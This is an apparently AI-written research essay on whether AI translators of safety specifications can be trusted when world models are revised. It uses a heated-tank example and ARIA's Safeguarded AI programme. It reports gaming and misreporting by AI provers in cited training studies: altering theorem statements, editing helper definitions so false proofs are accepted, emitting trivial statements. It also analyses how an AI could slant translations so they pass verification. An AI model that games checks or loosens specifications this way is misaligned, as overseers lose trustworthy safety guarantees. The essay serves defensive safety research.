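# Whether AI systems can be trusted to translate a safety specification into a revised world model

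## What happens to a safety specification when the world model changes

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that try to give an AI system a mathematical guarantee of acceptable behaviour, whereas current practice relies mostly on tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world, with named variables and dynamics. A safety specification is a formal statement, in the world model's variables, of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

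The specification is written in the world model's vocabulary. When someone revises the model, a variable may split in two, merge with another, or keep its name but change its meaning, and someone then has to translate the specification to fit. The translator will probably be an AI system, quite possibly the one that proposed the revision. A person then has to accept or reject the translation, and it is hard to find grounds for either decision.

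### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system switches an electric heater in a tank of water on and off. A simple world model has one variable for the water, its temperature T, and equations for how T rises and falls. The specification is T ≤ 80 °C at all times. The verifier checks a proof that, under those equations, the AI system never lets T go above 80 °C.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a general definition. Fix a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions from its history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state:

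m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here Δ means "distributions over" and P means "sets of". Returning a set of distributions allows for Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify choosing one distribution over another. A safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the number falls in a permissible range.

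The definition fixes S at the start, so a new model with a different set of states lies outside the domain of ψ. Strictly speaking, the old specification is neither satisfied nor violated in the new model, because it has no value there until someone defines one.

A rule about the controller's inputs and outputs alone, such as "send the off command whenever the sensor reads above 80", avoids this dependence on the world model. But it constrains only sensor readings and commands, not the physical outcomes people are worried about. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues more generally that input-output rules suffice for some properties of a neural network, but a rule about physical harm needs a model of the environment where the harm would occur. Its example specification caps at 1 in 10,000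 the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The formula contains a predicate, Harmed, whose definition can be written in the same modelling language as the dynamics, so an edit to the model can change what the specification requires without changing the formula.

### What a proof leaves open

The verifier takes the specification as given. It can establish that T stays at or below 80 in the model, but it doesn't check whether 80 was the right number or T the right quantity. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a sound bound and a proof short enough for a human to read and check. Even a level 10 verifier would certify a controller against a useless rule as readily as against a good one.

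The risk from errors in the world model can be bounded in some cases. In a simple case that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% when ε is 0.001 and n is 100. This bound doesn't cover errors in the specification itself. If the specification forbids the wrong thing, a policy can satisfy it and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent, even when the proof is flawless and the model is exact.

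Dalrymple and colleagues expect a small error in the specification to matter more as the controller gets more capable. People often replace a concept like harm with a proxy that is easier to measure, and the two may agree in ordinary situations but diverge once a strong optimiser targets the proxy (Goodhart's law). A translation that is wrong only in a few unusual states may therefore be harmless under a simple thermostat but dangerous under a planner that searches for efficient ways to heat water.

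### Why world models get revised

The people building these systems expect their world models to change, so one careful round of human work on the specification may not be enough.

The world changes after a model of it is built. One possible application listed in Dalrymple's thesis is updating models of the electricity network as households install rooftop solar panels. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume conditions will drift from those the model was built on.

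Sometimes the model was wrong to begin with. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the model appears inaccurate. A backup is needed because some controllers, such as one driving a car, can't safely be turned off mid-operation. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. Both suggestions seem sensible, and both create occasions to revise the model. They also put some pressure on the person who approves translations, because the plant may be running on its backup with the corrected model ready while the specification is still written in the old variables.

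A world model can also change in its level of detail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make a specification easier to express and a proof easier to find, with some loss of predictive accuracy. Modellers therefore have reason to split variables when predictions are poor and to merge them when proofs take too long. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for theoretical work, ARIA asks for a language in which people can state and verify that one model is a coarse-graining or a sound abstraction of another, meaning roughly that the coarser model allows for every behaviour of the finer one.

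Finally, people change their minds. Under the same call, stakeholders should be able to adjust the specification continually as their needs shift and unforeseen complications arise. This is reasonable, but it makes an auditor's job harder because the same edit can contain both a deliberate change of policy and a mistake in translation.

ARIA wants to make these revisions easier. It asks for version control over models, specifications and proofs, with incremental "patches" like those programmers exchange, and wants a small change in one component to require only small changes in the proofs. If that succeeds, revisions will presumably become frequent.

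### Why an AI will probably write both the revision and the translation

Dalrymple and colleagues see a role for AI in producing both world models and specifications. For world models, they point to language models that write probabilistic programs describing a system. They think this could scale because AI does most of the work. For specifications, they expect AI systems to suggest new ones, criticise proposals and produce examples on which two candidates differ. They rank ways of obtaining a specification from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Level 5 is a specification composed of parts that AI synthesises and humans audit. It ranks above hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties (level 3) and just below hand-written rules for comprehensive ones (level 6).

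That ranking assumes the audit works. The authors say that writing a comprehensive specification by hand takes substantial effort, and a team that had to repeat it for every revision of the world model would quickly fall behind. A system whose model is revised often is therefore likely to end up at level 5, where its safety depends on how well humans can audit a specification they did not write.

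ARIA's plans took the same approach from the beginning. In Dalrymple's original scheme, one fine-tuned model would discuss risks and benefits with stakeholders and propose patches to the specification. Others would read scientific papers, analyse data or question experts, and propose patches to the world model. Humans would review every patch. The scheme did give the two jobs to different systems, though all of them would start as copies of a frontier model.

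The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that a dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable because many of the capabilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA stopped selecting the team shortly before applications closed. Version 2.0 of the programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that the programme cancelled its machine-learning area and moved the £18 million earmarked for it into tools for modelling and verification. The programme also turned towards making society more resilient, and judged that timely international agreement had become less likely on "gatekeepers", which would let powerful AI act only with a verified proof of safety.

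In version 2.0, fleets of AI agents produce formal artefacts and a small trusted program checks the proofs, so it hardly matters who or what found them. Nothing comparable checks a specification, and this matters most for the translation problem. As verification scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must understand and audit with care. Under the thesis, human-AI teams still write and update the specifications together. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for software and interfaces, had already listed updating models and specifications after counterexamples or shortfalls among the uses to design for. Ammann explicitly assumes that AI can speed up this work a great deal without anyone having to trust it blindly, but she leaves open how much it can help, because that depends on how aligned and reliable the systems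 are.

Dalrymple was more optimistic in the ARIA interview. He said that a trusted proof-checking kernel gives an AI system feedback that is much harder to game than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover all cases rather than only some. That seems right as long as the specification doesn't change. If the system searching for the proof can also rewrite the specification, the proof only has to cover the cases included in the new specification, and the advantage over a test suite shrinks.

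*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sketches an agent that uses a language model to revise both its specification and its world model when it meets an unfamiliar environment. The language model proposes a specification, for example as a formula in temporal logic, and then writes a program that serves as the new world model. A verifier checks the program against the specification and may return counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise its work. The agent then acts, collects new experience and repeats the process. In Delgrange's example, a blocked corridor invalidates part of a warehouse delivery robot's original specification, so the language model refines the specification, regenerates the program and submits it for verification.

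This is a research agenda, and Delgrange reports no experiment with the loop. Still, it shows why it is natural to give both jobs to one system, since a system that has just worked out how the world differs from the old model is well placed to restate the rules. The weakness is that the verifier compares two texts written by the same system. If the refined specification dropped a rule about workers in the aisles along with the reference to the blocked corridor, the remaining rules could pass verification without the omission being detected. Delgrange warns that drift in the specification can amplify errors. But he also proposes rewarding the language model in training when verification succeeds, and a looser specification is, other things being equal, easier to satisfy.

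### Looser and stricter

A specification accepts some situations and forbids all others. A new specification is looser than the old one if it accepts some situation that the old one forbids, and stricter if it forbids some situation that the old one accepts. For a rule about temperature, a situation is a state of the tank. For a rule with a deadline, it is a timed sequence of events, such as an alarm followed by a shutdown 30 seconds later.

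A translated specification can be both looser and stricter than the original, because it may accept some situations the original rejects and reject others the original accepts. If it is neither looser nor stricter, the two specifications accept exactly the same situations.

Loosening the specification is the more obvious danger, because it lets the verifier certify behaviour that people had ruled out. Needless strictness also causes problems. A specification that accepts nothing is never looser than another, but no working controller can meet it. If a rule stops the plant every day, operators will look for a way around it.

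Comparing two specifications requires situations to which both apply. The old tank rule applies to values of T, and a new one applies to pairs of temperatures. Comparing them therefore also requires a state mapping, which describes each state of the revised model in the old variables, and it matters a good deal who chooses that mapping.

### Three changes to the tank

Suppose the heated tank stands in a plant room with two alarms, and the specification has three rules:

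- The water temperature T stays at or below 80 °C.
- The heater shuts down within 10 seconds of a gas alarm and within 60 seconds of a smoke alarm.
- The heater is off while the room is occupied.

An AI system now proposes a revised world model. It splits the temperature, merges the alarms and redefines "occupied".

The old model treated the water as well mixed, with a single temperature, T. The new one has a temperature near the top, T_top, and one near the bottom, T_bot. At least three translations of T ≤ 80 look reasonable: the higher of the two temperatures is at most 80, their mean is at most 80, or T_top is at most 80. If each temperature can be 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100, there are 25 possible states.

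| Translation | States accepted, of 25 | Top 90, bottom 70 | Top 70, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ≤ 80 | 9 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Mean ≤ 80 | 15 | accepted | forbidden |
| T_top ≤ 80 | 15 | forbidden | accepted |

In five of the 25 states, the water is well mixed, with T_top equal to T_bot. In these states, all three translations agree with the old rule, accepting 60, 70 and 80 and forbidding 90 and 100. A reviewer who tested only situations the old model could describe would find no fault in any of the translations. If the old rule settles only those five states, each of the other 20 can be either accepted or forbidden, which gives 2²⁰ specifications, a little over a million, that match the old one wherever it applies.

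The mean rule and the T_top rule each accept 15 states, but only 12 of these are the same. Each rule accepts three states that the other forbids, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other. The maximum rule accepts nothing that the other two forbid.

The right translation depends on the old rule's purpose, which the formula T ≤ 80 doesn't specify. If the rule was meant to protect the tank's lining from heat anywhere, the maximum temperature is the natural choice. If it was meant to limit the total heat in the tank, the mean is better. If it was meant to prevent scalding from an outlet at the top, that suggests using T_top.

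A translator could also defend T_top on the grounds that warm water rises, so the top is normally the hottest part. The T_top rule and the maximum rule do accept the same six of the 15 states in which the top is at least as hot as the bottom. But this defense relies on the revised model's dynamics ruling out a hotter bottom, and the same AI system that translated the specification wrote those dynamics. The bottom might well be hotter in a tank with its heating element at the base and poor circulation.

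The new model merges the gas alarm and the smoke alarm into a single variable, alarm, so any deadline based on it applies equally to gas and smoke. A 10-second deadline keeps the gas rule but forbids a shutdown 30 seconds after a smoke alarm, which the old rule allowed. A 60-second deadline keeps the smoke rule but lets the heater run for up to a minute after a gas leak triggers the alarm. Any deadline between the two is looser than the old rule for gas and stricter for smoke.

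The specification cannot be translated faithfully unless some other variable still distinguishes the two alarms. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model describe the world in enough detail to express the specifications of interest. A revision that loses this distinction fails that standard, so the reviewer may do better to send the model back than to choose a deadline.

A safety rule can change meaning when a revised world model redefines one of its terms. One example is the rule "heater off while occupied". In the old model, "occupied" means that a person is in the room. In the new one, it means that a sensor detects a staff badge, perhaps because the building collects badge data. Both versions of the rule forbid heating when a person with a badge is present and allow it when the room contains neither person nor badge. But the new version no longer protects a visitor without a badge,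 and it also forbids heating an empty room where someone has left a badge on a desk. The rule is therefore looser in the first case and stricter in the second, although its wording is the same. A comparison of the two specification files would show no differences, because the edit is in the world model, so a reviewer who looked only at the specification would miss the change.

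## How often AI translators get specifications wrong, and what they do when a looser one pays

The closest measurements of how often AI mistranslates a rule like the tank's come from autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language. A translator between world models starts from a formula, which leaves less room for misreading than prose does. But the formula T ≤ 80 leaves out the purpose of the limit, which a prose description might well have included. Error rates from autoformalization are therefore a rough guide, and the true rate for revised world models could be higher or lower.

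Researchers call a formal text faithful if it means the same thing as its source. An unfaithful translation may be a simple error. It may also be learned exploitation, where the system produces such translations because training rewarded them, whether or not it understands what it is doing. Or it may be deliberate slanting, where the system could have translated faithfully but chose a looser version because of what that version permits.

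### Error rates when nothing rewards loosening

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to turn 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces into specifications for Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust. Each problem describes in prose which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct, and the agent writes both as formal conditions. Before submitting, the agent can run the verifier, use a command line and try its drafts on sample cases.

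Verus specifications are logical formulas that don't normally run, so the team extended Verus to compile them into executable checks. They then ran each specification on hidden cases drawn from the contests' official tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's solutions. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every case, so an agent gained nothing by making it looser.

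Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, solved 77.8% of the tasks. Other frontier models solved 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models solved 21.5% to 25.5%. Agents often failed to specify problems that they could already solve in code. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some were too loose and accepted wrong outputs, and some were too strict and rejected correct ones.

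In an example from the paper, the task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, but the loose specification accepts any position that holds the number. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts position 3, although the leftmost is position 1 (counting from zero).

Conditions on inputs work the other way round, because adding one loosens the specification. If a specification admits only lists without repeats, the verifier checks the program only on those lists, and a program that fails on 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 can still pass. A reviewer could easily mistake this specification for one that is stricter than the problem. The rule about occupied spaces was loosened in the same way when "occupied" was narrowed to mean people wearing badges, since the rule then applied in fewer situations.

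The 77.8% may be too high, because a specification can pass every test and still be unfaithful. The measured success rate fell steadily as the team added more tests and more varied ones. The hacks also exposed failures that the official tests had missed.

Agarwal and colleagues also had a language model judge the specifications by reading them. It missed 26% of the failures that execution caught. If that rate held for Gemini's output, the judge would approve a faulty specification on about 6% of all tasks (26% of the 22.2% that failed). Anyone who plans to have a second AI system check a translated safety specification by reading it should probably expect a similar miss rate unless they have measured a different one.

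A more recent test found a much lower error rate for a newer model, but it checked for only one kind of mistake. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system translate problems with exactly one answer into Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts or rejects mathematical proofs. Each translated statement had a slot for the answer. If Lean accepts proofs for two different values in the slot, the statement must be wrong.

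In one of their examples, 12 candies are shared among some children, 4 to each, so there are 3 children. The formal statement left out the condition about 4 candies each and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted a proof for 3 and another for 6. This kind of loosening should worry a reviewer of safety rules, because the fault was an omission and everything left in the statement was correct.

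OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated 626 such problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and the test flagged 1.8% of them, or about 11. Three smaller open-weight translators did worse, with 5.4% of their statements flagged. But the test can flag only statements that have a proof, and Lean accepted a proof for only 46% of the statements from those three. Of the statements with a proof, about 12% were flagged.

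The true error rate is at least 1.8% and may be much higher. Lin and colleagues point out that the test misses mistranslations that still allow only one answer, and that their prover may overlook a second answer that exists. The provers were small, at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The test would also miss a statement so strict that it accepts no answer. And the method only works for problems with a single correct answer, which rules out most safety specifications. The rule T ≤ 80, for example, is supposed to accept many temperatures, so finding two that it accepts doesn't show that the translation is wrong.

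Newer models probably do translate better, but the drop from 22.2% failures to 1.8% flagged doesn't measure that progress, because the tests looked for different things. The Codeforces tests looked for mistakes in both directions across whole input formats, while the Lean test looked for surplus answers to mathematics problems.

Lin and colleagues found that recent AI judges are fairly good at recognising this kind of fault. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the 225 flagged statements from all their experiments on the smaller translators. Both judges called 187 of them unfaithful, and both called 17 faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two answers for each of those 17 and asked why, both judges reversed themselves on all of them. A judge told that something is wrong may simply agree, but the two accepted proofs show that the statement is unfaithful regardless of the judge's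 opinion.

### Three ways a translator can gain

Nobody in those two studies stood to benefit from a loose specification, but a translator working on a real safety specification, or its operator, might benefit from one.

Training is one way an AI system can benefit from a looser specification. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. If the score depends on whether a proof goes through, and the system has some control over what the proof must establish, a looser specification raises the score. Training then pushes the system toward looser specifications, even if the system doesn't want anything. Delgrange's proposal to reward a language model for successful verification would create this situation.

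A translator may also have to act under the specification later. The AI system that controls the heater might aim to supply plenty of hot water at low cost, and the specification limits how it can do so. Replacing T ≤ 80 with a limit on the mean temperature lets it run the top of the tank at 90 °C while the bottom is at 70 °C. A translator that expects to be the controller, and already has the controller's objective while translating, has a reason to prefer the mean. This requires more of the system than the training route does, since it has to connect its translation with its later operation of the plant. Developers could create that connection unintentionally if they scored one system on the whole cycle of revising the model, translating the rules and running the plant.

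If the plant is running on its backup controller and the translated specification fails verification, an operator who wants the system deployed will naturally ask for another translation. Retrying often works. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on writing the formal annotations that a prover needs to verify C programs, and found that five attempts instead of one doubled the success rate on average. But an operator who retries until verification succeeds is selecting for translations that are easy to satisfy, even if each was an honest attempt.

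Repeated attempts also wear down a judge. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, a study of how to train autoformalizers, measured how often language models reject translations that someone has deliberately corrupted. On undergraduate mathematics, one small model rejected 79.7% of them. If the model judges eight corrupted translations independently, the chance that it rejects all eight is

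0.797⁸ ≈ 0.16

which matches the figure that Huang and colleagues give for eight attempts. In the other 84% of cases at least one bad translation gets through. The model's rejection rate on simpler problems was 92.2%, and even that leaves only a 52% chance of stopping all eight. A reviewer who sees one approved translation should therefore ask how many others came before it. An approval on the first attempt is better evidence than the same approval on the eighth.

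### Training runs in which an easier statement paid

The best evidence about incentives concerns the first route, because developers of theorem-proving models have run into it repeatedly.

Huang and colleagues trained a system to translate problems into Lean. They rewarded it only when the Lean compiler accepted its output as well formed and a language model judged that output consistent with the original problem. To find out whether both checks were necessary, they removed one at a time. Without the consistency check, the translator quickly learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. On a set of undergraduate problems, all of its output compiled and none of it was consistent with the source. Without the compiler check, it learned to copy prose from the problem into its answer. The language model then judged 74.7% of the output consistent, but almost none of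 it compiled.

The irrelevant statement had a name that suited the problem, so anyone who skimmed the names would have noticed nothing odd. But the statement was false, so no prover could establish it, and it was not looser than the source. The translator was rewarded for statements that compiled, not for proofs, and it learned to produce whatever compiled most reliably. A reward for finished proofs would presumably have favoured statements that are trivially true. A safety specification like that would be vacuous, meaning that it holds for a reason unrelated to what it was meant to require.

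With both checks in place, Huang and colleagues saw no sign that the translator had learned to fool the judge. They reviewed 100 samples by hand and accepted 38.8%, whereas an AI judge accepted 50.4%. For a translator without their training, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge was too lenient by about 12 points in both cases, so training had not widened the gap. This is mildly reassuring, but the training run was short and used a small model and only 859 unlabelled problems. A longer run could still exploit the leniency that the judge showed even without training.

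In the other cases, provers altered the statements they were supposed to prove. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, trained a prover against a model that composed harder mathematics problems from existing ones. A separate translator with fixed weights put the problems into Lean, and the prover attempted 16 proofs of each. Provers that reason at length can correct their own mistakes as they go, but this also lets them replace a hard statement with a simpler one and prove that instead.

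The team normally halved the prover's reward for a proof that changed its statement. When they removed this penalty, along with a similar one for the model composing the problems, the share of theorems with at least one altered statement among the 16 attempts rose as follows:

| Training step | Theorems with an altered statement, no penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9% |
| 1 | 48.2% |
| 2 | 60.4% |
| 3 | 71.8% |
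| 4 | 74.1% |

With the penalty, the share stayed below 40% throughout.

This measure makes alterations look more common than they were in individual proofs, because a theorem counts if even one of its 16 attempts was altered. If alterations occurred independently across attempts, 74.1% of theorems would correspond to only about 8% of individual proofs, up from about 3% at the start. Alterations probably cluster on hard theorems, which would make the share of proofs higher. Either way, they clearly became more common, and the increase took four steps. The prover already altered statements for 43% of theorems before this training began, and the penalty didn't eliminate the alterations. Wang and colleagues chose a mild penalty because a strict ban would also have suppressed useful self-correction.

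*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model, built at the Chinese company Meituan, that translates mathematics into Lean and proves it. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the model's success rate on its training problems rose sharply, which made the team suspicious. Their checks confirmed that Lean accepted the code and that the target theorem still had its original wording. But the model could freely edit the material around the theorem, including helper definitions, and it had learned to get false proofs accepted by doing so.

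The team wrote a stricter check, which parses the code and compares its structure with the original, and resumed training from step 80 with a corrected reward. They then asked the exploiting model and the corrected model for proofs of 1,024 training problems and applied the checks in turn:

| Proofs remaining, of 1,024 | Exploiting model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the code | 1,003 | 715 |
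| The theorem's wording is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The stricter check also passes | 286 | 499 |

Checking the theorem's wording caught four of the exploiting model's proofs. The stricter check caught another 713, or 71% of those that had passed the earlier checks. The exploiting model did far better than the corrected one on the earlier checks but far worse on the stricter check. Even the corrected model produced 203 proofs that passed the earlier checks and failed the stricter one.

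A reviewer who compares only the wording of "heater off while occupied" before and after the revision is using roughly the same check that caught four proofs out of a thousand.

### Why freezing the specification is not an option

Developers now treat changes to the specification as a standard hazard. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a model can win a verifier's reward by changing the task. The model can weaken what the program must do until the requirement is trivially true, narrow the permitted inputs to exclude the difficult ones, or add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The paper cites earlier work that found weakened specifications when models wrote both the specifications and the code.

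Their remedy is an audit that overrides the verifier. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires an exact match with the one supplied, so it catches any clause that the model weakened, strengthened, added or dropped. A separate check looks for obligations that the program assumes and never proves. The scores then make cheating a losing strategy:

| What the model submits | Score |
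|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies only against an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues also count the required proof obligations before the model starts work. Otherwise the model could improve its score by setting itself easier ones.

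This didn't reduce capability. The share of held-out programs that passed verification rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on a set written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and from 56.3% to 100% on a set built from changes to real Python projects. The specifications in the second set have a median length of 117 lines, which a program can compare exactly in an instant.

Requiring an exact match with the old text can't protect a specification that has to change. It would reject every translation, including the faithful ones, because the old variables no longer exist. The defences in *GAR* and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* likewise depend on a fixed statement that the prover should have left alone. Of these training studies, only *FormaRL* dealt with outputs that were supposed to differ from their source, and its defence was a language model's judgment. The central difficulty with trusting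 an AI translator seems to be that the most effective protection against loosening forbids the edits a revised world model requires, so some other standard has to replace it.

A developer could still avoid part of the problem by keeping translation out of the reward. If a system trains only on proofs of specifications it can't edit, that training gives it no direct practice in loosening them. It might carry over habits from earlier training, as the prover in *GAR* apparently did, but the proof training wouldn't strengthen them. A reviewer can reasonably ask the developer whether the translator was ever rewarded for verifying against a specification it had written itself.

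### Errors, habits and intent

There is solid evidence that AI translators make plain errors. Even the best agent in *Verus-SpecGym* failed on more than a fifth of its tasks, though it had no incentive to fail. The evidence for learned exploitation is also good, but narrow. It shows that provers learn to alter statements, or the definitions around them, when this earns reward, and that a translator learns to ignore its source when nothing in the reward depends on the source. No translator in these studies learned to write subtly looser specifications that a competent judge accepted. Huang and colleagues looked for something close to this in their full method and didn't find it.

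In Xu and colleagues' study of 630 C programs, models under direct prompting sometimes got a proof through by deceiving the prover or ignoring constraints in the surrounding code. Excluding these cases lowered measured accuracy by about 20%. The experiment gave the models no reward, so the behaviour may be a habit from earlier training or an ordinary misunderstanding. "Deceiving" here describes the effect on the prover, which a confused model can also produce.

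None of these experiments provides evidence that AI systems slant translations deliberately, but none was designed to detect it. Detecting it would require showing that a system translates a rule faithfully when it has no stake in the result and loosens the same rule when it does. The altered statements in *GAR* don't show this, because a prover that changes a statement while working toward a proof could equally be acting on purpose or from a habit strengthened by training.

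Honest errors should scatter, making some rules too loose and others too strict. Errors from exploitation lean towards whatever the reward favoured and tend to repeat, as when one translator gave every problem the same answer, so a reviewer who compares many translations has a fair chance of noticing them. But the slant might be confined to a single clause in a long specification and backed by a plausible argument, such as the claim that the top of the tank is always the hottest part. Low error rates in tests where the translator has nothing to gain from slanting its translation are weak evidence against this.

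All of this evidence is indirect. None of these studies had an AI system translate a safety specification from one world model into another, or compared translators that stood to gain from a looser result with translators that did not. They also did not test the second and third incentives (acting under the specification and pleasing an operator who wants to deploy).

A direct test looks feasible. Researchers could write several dozen small world models with rules whose purpose they had recorded, revise each model as in the tank example, and write the faithful translations themselves. They would then give the same revisions to the same AI system under four conditions: with no stake in the result, after being told that it will control the plant afterwards, with an operator pressing for a specification that passes verification, and after training that rewards successful verification. They would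 need to count looser and stricter mistakes separately, because a translator could get about 10% of the rules wrong in every condition while the share of those mistakes that were too loose rose from half to nearly all.

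## Link the old and new variables and prove that nothing was loosened

A reviewer can demand a proof that a translated specification accepts nothing the old one forbade, even though they can't demand that the two texts match. A program can check such a proof, so this part of the review doesn't depend on the translator's honesty.

The proof applies the old rule to the new model through the state mapping, a function h that gives each new state s′ its description h(s′) in the old variables. Programmers have long used the same technique, called data refinement. For example, they can show that a program storing a set of customers as a sorted list gives the same answers as one storing the set itself. The mapping takes each list to the set of its entries.

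### The no-loosening condition

Write φ for the old specification and φ′ for the new one. The no-loosening condition is:

for every new state s′, if φ′(s′) then φ(h(s′))

So whenever the new rule accepts a state, the old rule must accept that state's old description. The converse rules out added strictness:

for every new state s′, if φ(h(s′)) then φ′(s′)

Only the specification φ(h(s′)) meets both conditions. A short program can write it by replacing each old variable with its definition in the new ones, which takes no judgment. If h defines T as the mean of the two temperatures, for example, T ≤ 80 becomes (T_top + T_bot)/2 ≤ 80. Almost all the judgment in a translation is therefore in the mapping h, so a reviewer who accepts h has more or less accepted the translation.

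A rule with a deadline applies to a sequence of states, so the proof applies h to each state. φ must accept the sequence h(s′₀), h(s′₁), h(s′₂), … whenever φ′ accepts s′₀, s′₁, s′₂ and so on. If the two models update at different rates, the mapping must also specify which moments correspond. For example, if the old model updates every minute and the new one every second, a mapping that keeps only every sixtieth state can miss a 30-second spell at 90 °C. Recording the highest temperature in each minute prevents this.

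The same idea applies to a cap on the probability of harm. If the new definition of harm includes every sequence that, under the mapping, counts as harm by the old definition, the probability of harm is at least as high under the new definition as under the old one. Keeping the cap at 1 in 10,000 therefore can't loosen the rule.

A solver tests the condition by looking for a counterexample, a new state that φ′ accepts but whose old description φ forbids. For simple arithmetic rules like the tank's, a standard constraint solver either finds such a state or proves that none exists, usually almost immediately. Rules about sequences of unlimited length are harder to check and typically need a proof by induction. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

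### Whoever writes the mapping decides which rule passes

For the split temperature, if h is the mean, the new rule "mean ≤ 80" passes immediately because both rules then reduce to the same formula. If h is the maximum, the solver returns a counterexample such as T_top = 90 and T_bot = 60. The new rule accepts this state because its mean is 75, but h maps it to an old temperature of 90, which the old rule forbids.

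For each translation and mapping, the table shows how many of the same 25 states the translation accepts but the old rule forbids under that mapping. It also adds a fourth candidate, the lower of the two temperatures.

| Translation | h = mean | h = maximum | h = T_top | h = minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ≤ 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ≤ 80 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| T_top ≤ 80 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
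| Minimum ≤ 80 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Every rule passes under its own mapping, even "minimum ≤ 80", which accepts a tank at 100 °C at the top and 60 °C at the bottom. A translator that chooses the mean rule can submit it with the mean mapping, and the proof will be valid, but it will show only that the translator's rule and mapping are consistent with each other.

A reviewer can limit h, for example by requiring it to return the old reading wherever the old model applied, so that if T_top and T_bot both equal t, h gives t. This rules out an h that maps every state to 20 °C, which would let a specification that accepts everything pass. But all four mappings in the table meet this requirement.

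In data refinement, callers can see the program's answers. A bad mapping usually makes the proof fail because the old and new answers don't match. World models allow a similar check because they predict observations as well as states. If the plant keeps its old thermometer, the new model should predict its reading, and the reviewer can require h to equal that prediction. Logged readings can then refute a bad mapping. For example, if the thermometer reads 75 when the top is at 90 and the bottom at 60, T never measured the maximum.

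I think that is the best available way to find out what T measured, but it doesn't show what the limit was for, so someone has to ask people. If the limit was meant to protect the lining, the lining could still overheat under a limit on the mean, even if the mean matches the thermometer closely.

### Requiring the old rule for every possible reading

If nobody can justify a single mapping, the reviewer can replace it with a relation that lists all the old readings a new state might correspond to. For the tank, let the relation allow every reading t between T_bot and T_top. The condition becomes:

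for every new state s′ and every old reading t allowed for s′, if φ′(s′) then φ(t)

The allowed readings include the higher of the two temperatures, so φ′ can accept a state only if that temperature is at most 80. Only "maximum ≤ 80" and stricter rules meet this condition. The mean rule fails because it accepts a top of 90 with a bottom of 60, and the T_top rule fails because it accepts a top of 70 with a bottom of 100.

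A relation also works when the rules set both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose the plant must also keep the water at 60 °C or above to kill bacteria. Mapping T to the maximum is cautious for the upper limit but turns the lower one into "maximum ≥ 60", which accepts a bottom temperature of 40 °C. Mapping T to the minimum is cautious for the lower limit but loosens the upper one. Under the relation, the hottest reading must meet the upper limit and the coldest must meet the lower one, so the translator can't tighten one limit by loosening the other.

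The relation must be conservative about the link between the two models, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for similar caution in the world model itself. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects conservatively.

The drawback is that the maximum rule forbids six of the 15 states that the mean rule accepts, and if the limit was really about total heat, the plant loses those states without any benefit. People can narrow the relation when they have evidence, such as a record of why the limit exists. This at least puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a translator that proposes a looser rule has to make a specific claim that someone can test.

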